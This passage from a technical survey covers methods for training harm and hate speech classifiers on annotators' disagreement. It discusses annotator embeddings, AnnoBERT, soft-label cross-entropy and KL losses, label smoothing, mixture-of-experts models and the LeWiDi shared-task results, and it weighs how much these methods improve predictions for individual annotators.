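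If AART has no interaction, its lead over heads comes from a better estimate of each annotator's threshold. That would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that label frequencies did better than free vectors on the same tweets. Tuning may also explain a little of the lead, because AART had its own settings to tune, with nine combinations for the version with the contrastive loss.

The fairness tests compare accuracy between groups of annotators. One test separates the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority from everyone else. On the racial-bias tweets, the accuracy gap between these groups was 0.20 for the majority-label model, 0.04 for heads and 0.05 for AART. On MultiDomain Agreement, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.07 with either method, and on irony only from 0.14 to 0.12. The other test separates the quarter with the fewest labels. On MultiDomain Agreement, this gap was 0.03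 for the majority-label model, 0.14 for heads and 0.06 for AART, so AART was fairer than heads to annotators with few labels but less fair than the majority-label model. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the better-served group, so the gaps are best read alongside the F1 scores.

### Using annotators to predict the majority label

*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses information about annotators to improve a single, aggregated prediction. It first applies collaborative topic regression, a method from recommender systems, to find topics in the training comments and give each annotator a vector of ten numbers, one for their sensitivity to each topic. It computes these vectors before training the classifier and, in the main version, keeps them fixed during training.

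The training data contains two copies of each contested comment. One carries the average vector of the annotators who called the comment hateful, and the other carries the average vector of those who did not. Each copy also ends with a word for its label, such as "misogynistic" or "not". As described, the training input includes the answer, but the model must also have learned from the text, since it works on test comments that lack the word. For a test comment, the model averages the vectors of the people who labelled it and predicts their aggregated label. Nobody has labelled a new comment on a website, so the operator would have to choose whose vectors to use.

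Yin and colleagues tested AnnoBERT on 6,124 Reddit posts labelled for misogyny, about 8% of them positive, and on Dynabench, a set of 41,094 texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. On the Reddit posts, macro F1 rose from 66.3 with ordinary BERT to 69.3, a gain of less than two standard errors, and recall of misogynistic posts rose from 30% to 37%. On Dynabench, the two models scored almost the same, at 76.0 and 76.2. When Yin and colleagues sampled Dynabench so that hateful texts were as rare as misogynistic posts in the Reddit data, AnnoBERT scored 59.7 and BERT 54.2, so AnnoBERT seems to help most when hate is rare.

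The reported gain is larger on contested Reddit posts, at 5.1 points. But all 102 misogynistic posts in the test set were contested, so this is the same improvement in recall measured on a smaller set.

Vectors learned together with the classifier, as in AART, did much worse in AnnoBERT. They scored 66.4 on the Reddit posts, no better than plain BERT, and 64.8 on Dynabench, 11 points below plain BERT. They also had 768 entries instead of ten, which may explain the lower scores. AnnoBERT compares different kinds of annotator vectors but doesn't test a model that keeps the label words and six extra layers without any annotator vectors. Its gain over BERT could therefore come from the label words or the extra layers.

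### Threshold, topic or batch?

An annotator's vector can improve predictions without describing the annotator's views. Suppose annotators F and G have the same threshold for calling a comment harmful, but 60% of the comments given to F are harmful, compared with 20% of those given to G. F's annotation embedding will make F look stricter. An offset learned together with the text term is less prone to this error, because the text term already predicts more "harmful" labels on F's comments. But if the encoder misses the slang of some forum, and F labelled most of that forum's comments, training may compensate by changing F's offset. The model's predictions for F would then be wrong on comments from everywhere else.

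The experiments can't rule this out, because each annotator's test comments come from the same collection as their training comments. A vector that encodes a quirk of the batch improves predictions on both. A harder test on MultiDomain Agreement would be to learn an annotator's vector from tweets on two of the three topics and predict that annotator's labels on the third.

Dynabench is an extreme case because each text has only one annotator, the person who wrote it, so an annotator's vector is also an author's vector. Yin and colleagues also built vectors from raw label histories, with a zero for every text the annotator had not labelled. The vectors for three people who had labelled almost 35% of the texts were far apart, while those for the other 17 were close together. The distances mostly reflected how much each person had labelled, a problem the topic vectors did not have.

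Plots of embeddings are also easy to overinterpret. Deng and colleagues found that the annotation embeddings for MultiDomain Agreement form a spectrum, and suggested that it may reflect political beliefs. But because there are only two possible labels, each embedding is a weighted average of the same two vectors and lies on the line between them. The embeddings would therefore form a spectrum whatever caused people's label frequencies to differ.

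Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. The vectors of the two groups were clearly separated, and those of real annotators also spread out according to how often they agreed with the majority. So the vectors contain this information, but AART may be unable to use it. Predicting the labels of someone who always contradicts the majority requires reversing the text term, but an offset can only shift it. The contrastive loss can separate two annotators' vectors without improving the predictions for either.

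In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) build annotator vectors without training a classifier on the labels. A language model assigns a probability to each possible label, and conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a score for how unusual the annotator's choice was. The three quartiles of an annotator's scores form the vector. Lai and colleagues use these vectors to compare people with language models, even across datasets, but not to predict anyone's labels. The quartiles don't record topics, so an annotator who is unusually strict about religion and one unusually strict about politics can get the same vector. The vector also depends on which comments the annotator labeled, since hard comments produce unusual labels from anyone.

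The surest way to distinguish differences between annotators from differences between the batches they labeled is to have everyone label the same comments, as in DICES-350. If some annotators then choose a label more often than others, the comments they were shown can't be the reason.

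## How is a classifier trained on label distributions?

Soft-label training uses an ordinary classifier, with one encoder and one output layer, and changes only the training target. For a comment that two of three annotators called harmful, the target is 2/3 instead of 1. Peterson and colleagues helped popularise the method in 2019 with image classifiers trained on about 51 labels per image.

### The loss and its gradient

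Let qₖ be the share of a comment's annotators who chose label k, and pₖ the model's probability for that label. The usual loss is soft cross-entropy:

H(q, p) = − Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

If all annotators agree, the soft-label loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Comment 3 in the earlier example has a soft label of 2/3. If the model gives it a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.127 against the majority label and 2/3 × 0.127 + 1/3 × 2.127 = 0.794 against the soft label.

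Soft cross-entropy doesn't fall to zero even when the model matches the annotators exactly. At p = 2/3 it is still 0.637, which is the entropy of the soft label, a measure of how evenly the annotators split. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this amount:

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) = H(q, p) − H(q).

In the example, it is 0.794 − 0.637 = 0.157. The entropy H(q) depends only on the votes, so training can't change it, and the two losses have the same gradient. Softmax gives log pₖ = sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ is the score for label k. Because the shares add up to 1,

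H(q, p) = log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − Σₖ qₖsₖ, and therefore ∂H/∂sₖ = pₖ − qₖ.

The gradient for each score is the predicted share minus the observed share, and training moves the score in the opposite direction. For comment 3, the gradient of the "harmful" score is 0.88 − 0.67 = +0.21, so training lowers the score. If the target is the majority label instead, the gradient is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so training raises the score.

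*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech classifiers, uses soft cross-entropy for one model and KL divergence for another. It computes the KL divergence with base-2 logarithms, which make the gradient 1.44 times larger than natural logarithms would but don't change the target.

### The link to individual labels

Someone could also train an annotator-blind model on every individual label, by showing it comment 3 three times, twice labelled "harmful" and once "not harmful". If comment i has nᵢ labels, of which nᵢₖ are label k, the total loss for the comment is

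− Σⱼ log pᵢ(yᵢⱼ) = − Σₖ nᵢₖ log pᵢₖ = nᵢ H(qᵢ, pᵢ).

This is soft-label training with each comment weighted by its number of annotators. For comment 3, the three losses add up to 2.38, which is three times 0.794. If every comment has the same number of labels, the weight only changes the size of the training steps. Otherwise, comments with more labels count for more, as they do with per-annotator heads. That is reasonable to the extent that a share based on five votes is more reliable than one based on fewer. But if the dataset's builders collected extra votes on difficult comments, those comments will dominate training.

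The text-only baseline of Deng and colleagues was therefore effectively a soft-label model, and comparing it with annotator embeddings measures how much annotator identities add to soft labels. The study by Davani and colleagues did not include a soft-label model as a control.

### What each target converges to

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy leads to the average target among comments that the model can't tell apart. Suppose that a share π of a large pool of annotators would find such comments harmful, and that n annotators drawn at random label each one. The average soft label is then π, whatever the value of n. The average majority label is the probability that more than half of the n annotators say "harmful":

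Σₖ C(n, k) πᵏ(1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. For π = 0.8 and n = 5, the probabilities of five, four and three "harmful" votes are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to 0.94.

| Share of the pool who find the comment harmful | Perfect soft-label model | Perfect model of 3-person majorities | Perfect model of 5-person majorities | Perfect model of 25-person majorities |
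|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A classifier trained on majority votes overstates how much annotators agree, especially when more people label each comment. Its 0.94 is a correct estimate of how often the majority of a five-person panel would call the comment harmful, not of the share of individual annotators who would.

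Both kinds of perfect model cross 0.5 at the same point and rank comments in the same order, so a site that removes everything above 0.5 would remove the same comments with either. The choice matters if the site uses another threshold or shows the probability to a moderator. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the model of five-person majorities flags a comment that 80% of the pool find harmful, while the soft-label model doesn't. Because the sharpening follows a regular curve, an operator can also try to undo it after training, so post-hoc calibration is an alternative to soft-label training.

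When data is limited, as it is for real models, the training target can also affect the classifier's decisions. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyse a simplified mathematical model of labelling in *How many labelers do you have?* and find that methods using all the labels learn faster than methods using aggregated ones, provided the methods make correct assumptions about how people label or can learn this from the data. Methods using aggregated labels are more robust when those assumptions are wrong.

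Experiments differ on how much soft labels improve a classifier's decisions. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) finds that soft labels add 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on a deliberately ambiguous set, compared with majority labels from the same new annotations of images. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (2024), Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues found almost no difference in macro F1 between the two kinds of label on hate speech. They trained the encoder RoBERTa-large on about 42,000 comments from HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, most of which had few votes.

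### Noise in a target built from three or five votes

A soft label is right on average but can be far off for a single comment. Its standard error is √(π(1 − π)/n), where π is the share of the annotator pool that finds the comment harmful and n is the number of annotators who label it. For a comment that 80% of the pool find harmful, the standard error is 0.23 with three annotators and 0.18 with five. With three annotators, all three agree on such a comment 52% of the time, which makes the soft label identical to the majority label. The soft label is 2/3 in 38% of cases and 1/3 in 10%.

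These errors cancel out over many similar comments as long as the model doesn't memorise each target, so it can learn a good deal from even three votes per comment. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on the chatbot conversations of DICES-990 and measured the KL divergence between their predictions and the votes of the full set of annotators. The divergence was 0.323 with majority labels, 0.082 with soft labels from three votes and 0.054 with soft labels from 58. The three-vote figure may be too low, because Kohli used the full set of votes on other conversations to decide when to stop training.

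One way to reduce the noise is to add a small constant a to the count of each of the K labels. The target for label k then becomes (nₖ + a)/(n + aK). With two labels and a = 0.5, three votes out of three give 0.875 instead of 1, and two out of three give 0.625. This pulls every target towards an even split, but it avoids treating a label as certain because three people agreed on it.

Khurana and colleagues instead apply softmax to the vote counts, which turns a 3–0 vote into 0.95 and a 2–1 vote into 0.73. The result depends on the number of votes as well as how they split. For comments that 80% of the annotator pool find harmful, a perfect model trained on these targets would output 0.64 with one annotator per comment, 0.79 with three and 0.88 with five. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has between one and five labels per comment, so a model trained on it this way partly learns how many people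 voted.

Another option is to train on one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing a label at random from a comment's votes on each pass through the data gives the same expected loss and gradient as the soft label. The draws add noise to the gradient, mostly on evenly split comments. In a second version, which they call multipass, the model cycles through the actual votes.

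They tested both on CIFAR-10H, the image data of Peterson and colleagues, and measured cross-entropy against all of an image's votes. With five votes per image, the error was 0.586 for soft labels, 0.560 for random draws and 0.565 for multipass. With all the votes, soft labels and random draws did about equally well, at 0.510 and 0.505, while majority labels had an error of 0.728. The advantage over soft labels with few votes is uncertain, because soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25 by about as much as they trailed random draws with five. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the effect. They also trained the image models from scratch, so a pretrained language model may respond differently.

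### Soft labels as a second task

A classifier can learn the official label and the soft label together. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) give the network one output for each label and add the two losses. The soft-label output serves only to improve the official-label output, by making the model less confident on items that people found ambiguous.

Fornaciari and colleagues tested this on two language tasks unrelated to harm, tagging words by part of speech and deciding whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. With the best of three losses for the second output, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 86.8% on tagging, from 85.8% to 86.3% on a separate tagging test set, and from 73.6% to 77.1% on stems. The official labels were not the annotators' majority votes, so the votes might have helped only because they added a second source of information. They therefore repeated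 the experiment with the majority votes as the main training target. Accuracy again rose on all three tests, by 0.8, 1.4 and 6.1 points with the best loss.

However, F1 on the stem task fell in five of the six comparisons. Higher accuracy with lower F1 suggests that the models got better at predicting the common label but worse at predicting the rare one, which would be a poor tradeoff for a harm classifier.

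One of the three losses was inverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

Inverse KL divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that no annotator chose, so Fornaciari and colleagues used softmax to keep every label's share above zero. They expected inverse KL to work best because it favours narrow predictions. It usually did, but the differences between the losses were not significant.

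The direction of the KL divergence matters if the model should output the annotators' actual shares. For comments the model can't tell apart, ordinary KL leads to the average of the targets, while inverse KL averages their logarithms. For example, if 80% of the pool find such comments harmful and five annotators label each one, the average vote is 4–1. When the targets are softmaxes of the vote counts, inverse KL makes the model's two scores differ by three, so it outputs 0.95 instead of 0.8. A model trained on majority votes would output about the same, 0.94.

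### Label smoothing as a control

Soft labels might help only because they make a model less confident. Label smoothing does that without any information about annotators. It moves a fixed fraction α of the target from the majority label to an even split over all K labels:

target for label k = (1 − α) × [1 if k is the majority label, otherwise 0] + α/K.

With two labels and α = 0.3, the target is 0.85 for the majority label of every comment, whether the annotators split 3–0 or 2–1.

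Kohli compared label smoothing with soft labels on ChaosNLI, where 100 annotators judged whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average KL divergence from the annotators' label distribution was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with soft labels. Smoothing thus achieved 57% of the improvement that soft labels did, without using any dissenting labels. Comparing soft labels only with majority labels will therefore overstate how much of the gain comes from the annotators' disagreement.

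The results for easier and harder items show that the remaining part comes from the annotators. The table divides the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed, and lower values are better.

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
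| Soft label from 100 votes | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beats soft labels on the most disputed items but has more than twice their error on the clearest ones. Kohli also trained on labels from 80 annotators and tested against the other 20, to check that the soft-label model hadn't just learned the habits of one group of annotators. Soft labels still had the lower divergence, at 0.171 compared with 0.212 for the best smoothing. These results come from sentence pairs with far more votes than harm datasets usually have, so it is unclear how much of the gain smoothing can match on comments with three votes.

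### Ordered severity scales

Cross-entropy ignores the order of labels. Suppose every annotator rates a comment "severe" on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. One model gives "severe" a probability of 0.6 and "moderate" 0.4, and another gives "severe" 0.6 and "none" 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.51, although "none" is much further from "severe" than "moderate" is.

The ranked probability score fixes this by adding up the squared differences between the model's and the annotators' cumulative shares, meaning the share of annotators at or below each level. The first model's cumulative shares are off by 0.4 at one level, for a loss of 0.16, and the second model's are off by 0.4 at three levels, for a loss of 0.48. As with cross-entropy, a perfect model would still predict the annotators' distribution, so the order of the levels matters only when the model can't match that distribution exactly.

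A simpler approach is to predict the average severity, but this discards how the annotators' labels were distributed. A comment that half the annotators call "none" and half "severe" has the same average as one that half call "mild" and half "moderate". Kohli suggests that smoothing towards neighbouring levels could bring predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on ordered scales. Kohli has not tested this, and expects that it still couldn't identify which items are ambiguous.

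### Do the more elaborate methods win?

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 14 training methods, six datasets and six evaluation metrics. Some of the methods train directly on new metrics that Kurniawan and colleagues derived from fuzzy set theory, in which an item can partly belong to a category.

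Two simple methods, training on individual labels and training on soft labels, did best across the metrics. Both beat training on the new metrics, even though that optimises an evaluation measure directly. The derivation above predicts that the two simple methods will perform similarly, since they differ only in how they weight comments and in the randomness of the training steps. The result favours starting with plain soft cross-entropy and switching to a more complicated loss only if it performs better. As Kohli points out, the study did not vary the number of votes, so it doesn't show how many the simple methods need.

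In a follow-up, *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), the same group found that such methods can also make a model fairer than training on majority labels does, but only in certain configurations.

### What one distribution per comment leaves out

Suppose ten annotators label a joke about religion and a joke about disability, and five find each one harmful. The same five people may object to both jokes, or five may object to the first and the other five to the second. If a site shows all ten people both jokes, five of them see two jokes they find harmful in the first case, and all ten see one in the second. Both jokes have a soft label of 0.5 in either case, so even a model that predicts soft labels perfectly can't distinguish the two cases.

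Xu and Jurgens sort methods by whether they predict a consensus label, each annotator's label, a group's label or a distribution of labels. Averaging the predictions for all annotators gives a distribution, but the individual predictions can't be recovered from it. A soft-label model's best guess for each annotator is therefore the label it predicts most people will choose, even for annotators who will choose a different one.

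## Do these models predict individual annotators better than an annotator-blind model?

An annotator-blind model predicts the same label for every annotator, so whenever two annotators disagree, it is wrong about one of them. For example, two of Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators marked 33.2% and 55.3% of the same comments as sexist. They must have disagreed on at least 22.1% of the comments, so an annotator-blind model could average at most 89% accuracy across the two.

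A model with one extra number per annotator could recover much of that loss by treating one annotator as stricter than the other, without any information about what either finds sexist. A gain over an annotator-blind model is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any annotator's views.

### A fair test

All models in the test should predict the same individual labels, on comments that none of them saw in training. Holding out single labels isn't enough, because a model trained on C's and D's labels for comment 3 of the earlier example can do well on E's label by memorising the comment. The models should also use the same encoder and get equal tuning.

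Three versions of the model can then separate thresholds from views about content:

| Version | Score for annotator j on comment i | What a gain over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator-blind | tᵢ | |
| Offset only | tᵢ + bⱼ | Annotators have different thresholds |
| Full model | tᵢ + bⱼ + uⱼ · vᵢ | Annotators differ over particular content |

The annotator-blind model should train on every individual label. Otherwise, gains from soft labels alone could be mistaken for gains from knowing who the annotator is. On a five-point scale, each annotator's offset needs one number per point, so that the model can represent someone who never uses the ends of the scale.

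A fourth run trains the full model on shuffled identities. For each training comment, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels among the people who annotated it. On comment 3, for example, C and D answered "harmful" and E "not harmful", so these three labels are shuffled among C, D and E. This breaks the link between people and labels, while every comment keeps its soft label and every annotator keeps the same set of comments. Renaming A as B throughout the data would not break the link, because the model would learn A's habits under B's name. If the retrained model still beats the annotator-blind one on the real test labels, the advantage comes from its extra parameters or from differences between the sets of comments that annotators labelled.

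Another check, which needs no retraining, is to compute AUC separately for each annotator. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding an annotator's offset to a fixed text term doesn't change the order of that annotator's comments, so it doesn't change their AUC, and any improvement has to come from the interaction.

The published comparisons do not meet this test. The table covers the studies already described and two others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares six models, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition.

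| Study | Annotator-blind model scored on individual labels? | Offset-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | No | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, trained on individual labels | Only an approximation, the annotation embedding |
| Mokhberian and colleagues | Yes, but trained on majority labels | Not as a separate control |
| Sarumi and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, trained on mean ratings | No |
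| Leonardelli and colleagues | No, only the most frequent label | No |

None of them appears to have tried shuffled identities.

### Seven corpora under one protocol

Sarumi and colleagues compared five methods on seven corpora with yes-or-no labels. Their text-only baseline is a RoBERTa encoder already trained to represent whole sentences. The simplest annotator model adds a token to the vocabulary for each annotator and appends that annotator's token to the comment. Each token starts as a random vector, which training adjusts along with the rest of the model.

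The scores are macro F1 on individual labels, and the same annotators appear in the training and test sets. The last column gives the token's gain when the model's individual predictions for each comment are combined by majority vote and compared with the majority label.

| Corpus and judgement | Text only | Identity token | Per-annotator heads | Token's gain on individual labels | Token's gain on majority labels |
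|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 68.6 | 77.6 | 71.7 | +9.0 | −0.5 |
| Gab Hate Corpus (hate speech) | 68.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 | +8.0 | +2.2 |
| Social Chemistry (who is at fault in a personal conflict) | 53.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | +5.2 | +7.1 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensiveness) | 73.0 | 77.7 | 75.7 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 85.9 | 88.5 | 82.3 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
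| GoEmotions (six emotions) | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.3 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 61.7 | 62.1 | 56.6 | +0.4 | −3.2 |

The token beat the text-only model on every corpus, although the 0.4-point gain on ArMIS is negligible. A tenth of that corpus is about 94 tweets with three labels each, so one or two labels can account for the difference. HS-Brexit is also small, with about 670 test labels, but its gain is over 20 times as large.

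On the three hate speech and offensiveness corpora, the gain nearly disappears once the predictions are combined by majority vote. This is expected if the token mostly encodes how strict each annotator is. Raising the scores for strict annotators and lowering them for lenient ones corrects many individual predictions but often leaves the majority unchanged.

Heads beat the text-only model on four corpora and lost on three. The comparison is not quite fair to heads, because Sarumi and colleagues built them on BERT-base, as Davani and colleagues had done, while the other models used the sentence encoder. Sarumi and colleagues had hypothesized that giving each annotator more parameters helps, and had expected heads to win. The results still count against that hypothesis.

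They also designed a "composite" vector for each annotator from the average text vector of the comments that person labelled positive and the average of those they labelled negative. Used alone as the starting point for the annotator's token, it did no better than text only, to within a tenth of a point, on six of the seven corpora. The exception was Social Chemistry, where it scored 58.6. A possible reason is that averages over thousands of comments are too similar for the model to tell annotators apart. Annotators in the Gab Hate Corpus have about 4,800 labels each, compared with about 46 in Social Chemistry.

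Adding the composite vector to the random identity token raised the score by 1.9 points on Social Chemistry and by at most 0.4 on any other corpus. Social Chemistry also includes other texts by its annotators, and two methods that build a vector of each annotator's writing from those texts scored 56.7 and 57.1, below the 58.5 of the token alone. The token alone therefore matched or nearly matched every more complex design on six corpora and scored modestly lower than the best design on Social Chemistry.

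The token's success is surprising because the learned annotator vector that Deng and colleagues used raised accuracy on MultiDomain Agreement by only 0.6 points. One reason may be that Sarumi and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data instead of three, so the individual vectors had more time to move away from their random starting points.

### A mixture of experts

Xu and colleagues tested a more elaborate design, DEM-MoE, on five datasets. Three concern harm: 1,500 Reddit comments from POPQUORN rated for offensiveness, the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, and the chatbot conversations of DICES-350. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted rating and the rating a particular annotator gave.

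DEM-MoE joins three vectors into one input x: the text vector from an encoder called ModernBERT, a learned vector for the annotator, and learned vectors for the annotator's demographic attributes. A small layer, the gate, uses x to give each of several "experts" a weight. The experts are small networks that all receive x, and the model keeps only the two or three with the highest weights. It combines their outputs as

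h = Σₖ gₖ fₖ(x),

where gₖ is the weight of expert k and fₖ(x) its output. A final linear layer turns h into a rating. Extra terms in the loss push the model to use all the experts and to make them differ. The idea is that people with similar backgrounds may judge in similar ways, so the model should be able to share an expert between them. Whether demographic attributes add anything to an annotator's identity is the subject of the next section.

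The competitors include a text-only ModernBERT, trained to predict each comment's mean rating. This makes a suitable annotator-blind control if the training uses squared error, as regression normally does. For a prediction p and nᵢ ratings with mean ȳᵢ,

Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − p)² = nᵢ(ȳᵢ − p)² + Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)².

The last term doesn't depend on p, so training on the mean is equivalent to training on every individual rating, with the same caveat about weighting as for soft labels.

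On toxicity, DEM-MoE had the lowest error in every demographic group of annotators. On offensiveness, it did best in every breakdown except race. On safety, it did worse than an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA language model that Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the text and a description of the annotator's demographics. They attribute this to the weak link between demographics and ratings in the safety data, which gives the gate little useful information.

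The error measure may have helped LLaMA too. The median is the single guess that minimizes absolute error, but models trained with squared error predict something closer to the mean. On the three-point safety scale, always guessing the mean rating gives an error of 0.829. If one ignores the middle option, "unsure", that error implies that about 29% of labels are at one end of the scale and 71% at the other. Always guessing the more common end, without reading the items, would then give an error of 0.59. A language model that outputs a rating instead of an average can benefit from this.

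Jury learning is the closest competitor in design, since it also combines text, annotator and demographic vectors. It often came second but did much worse on toxicity, although Gordon, Lam and colleagues had developed it on those same toxicity ratings. *Jury Learning* reports a mean absolute error of 0.27 for the average rating of a ten-person jury, compared with 0.41 for a model that ignores who is on the jury. This figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts individuals, because averaging ten predictions cancels much of the error for each juror. A model with only per-annotator offsets would also capture the difference between a strict jury and a lenient one.

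Matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each annotator and each comment without using the text, generally did worst. This was almost certain to happen because no test comment appears in the training data, so the model has no useful vector for it and can at most reflect the annotator's general habits. It still beat LLaMA on ratings of how doctors talk to patients, where those habits seem to matter a great deal.

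The reason for DEM-MoE's lead is harder to identify. Xu and colleagues let it train for up to 50 passes over the data, compared with 10 for the text-only model and jury learning, although all three could stop early. They also report that annotator overlap between the training and test data was 92% for offensiveness but only 40% for toxicity, and the model gives every unseen annotator the same default vector. If 40% is the share of test annotators who also appear in training, most of the advantage on toxicity must come from something other than knowledge of individuals. The lack of a comparison with an offset-only model also matters more here than it does for yes-or-no labels, because a five-point scale leaves a lot of room for personal rating habits.

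### The shared tasks

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which research teams train models on the same data and submit predictions for a hidden test set. The 2023 edition used four harm datasets (HS-Brexit, MultiDomain Agreement, ConvAbuse and ArMIS) and received submissions from 30 teams. The organisers scored predictions against soft labels with cross-entropy and against a single label with F1. They did not score predictions for individual annotators, so the 2023 results don't show whether multi-annotator models predict those annotators better than an annotator-blind model does.

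The 2025 edition did have such a track, but its four datasets were about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference, not harm. In the soft-label track, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item. In the other track, which the organisers call perspectivist, they predicted the label each annotator chose. Leonardelli and colleagues report these errors for individual labels:

| Dataset | Annotators | Most frequent label | Best system |
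|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm, 6-point scale | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrases, 11-point scale | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference, three labels, several allowed | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

For irony, the error is the share of wrong labels, and for inference it is a version of that measure for multiple labels. For the other two tasks, it is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. The best system for sarcasm was therefore off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

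The irony task is the most similar to harm classification because it has short social media texts, yes-or-no labels and hundreds of annotators. Only one team did significantly better there than always guessing the most frequent label, by 2.7 points. That lead includes everything the system learned from both the text and the annotators' past labels.

The large improvements on the paraphrase and inference datasets don't carry over to comment moderation. The same four people labelled the items in both datasets and wrote explanations of their answers. All three leading systems used these explanations, but a website's classifier normally has only the comment.

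*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner of the LeWiDi-2025 competition, a large language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with disagreement and then on the competition data. To predict an annotator's label, the system fits as many of that person's earlier labels as it can into the prompt, followed by the new item. Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system one at a time and found that these examples produced large gains on all the datasets, while demographic information made almost no difference. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also prompted a language model with the annotator's earlier labels, but used only ten well-chosen examples. An annotator can therefore be represented by a list of their decisions instead of a learned vector, which avoids retraining for each new annotator.

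The three best systems in the soft-label track all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. But modelling individuals wasn't necessary to match the best result on irony, where a team without any annotator information tied for first place. It trained several multilingual encoders directly on the soft labels and averaged their predictions. Its Manhattan distance from the annotators' distribution was 0.428, compared with 0.422 for the winner. With two labels, this distance is twice the error in the predicted share, so both were off by about 21 percentage points.

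### The ceiling on any prediction

No model can match every label, because annotators don't always agree with themselves. Suppose an annotator has a usual answer to each comment and departs from it with probability e. If they label the comment twice, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Xu and Jurgens cite an inconsistency rate of about 25%. Setting 2e(1 − e) to 0.25 gives e = 0.146, so a perfect model of the annotator's usual answers would match about 85% of their labels.

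The ceiling is lower if the slips are concentrated on difficult comments. In the extreme case, the annotator answers at random on half the comments and consistently on the rest. They still contradict themselves 25% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 75%. For yes-or-no labels, the ceiling always lies between these two cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga's carefully selected annotators contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, so their ceiling is between 93.4% and 96.6%.

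The best system predicted 71.1% of the irony labels correctly. If the irony annotators were inconsistent 25% of the time, the best score any system could reach was only 4 to 14 points higher.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed the disagreement deconvolution to remove this noise from the test. It estimates how often annotators would contradict themselves and uses this to separate each annotator's stable opinion from random variation. It then compares the classifier's prediction for a comment with every annotator's stable opinion, rather than with the single aggregated label used in a standard test. Under this test, a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

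Most of this drop reflects disagreement between annotators, because the method has already tried to remove their accidental errors and the classifier made few errors against the aggregated labels. The drop therefore measures what annotator-blind models leave unexplained, and how much a model of individual annotators could gain. Some of it comes from differences in annotators' thresholds, because a single score can't be right for both a strict annotator and a lenient one.

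### How large is the gain, and how much of it is an offset?

For yes-or-no labels of hate and offensiveness, the best estimate of the gain comes from identity tokens, which raised macro F1 by 0.4 to 9.0 points over a text-only model. The gain in accuracy can be far smaller, as Deng and colleagues found on HS-Brexit. Their models gained about 5.5 points of accuracy on the five-point toxicity scale, which leaves more room for personal rating habits. Annotator models have helped least where annotators hardly disagree, as in the two small datasets on which annotator embeddings failed.

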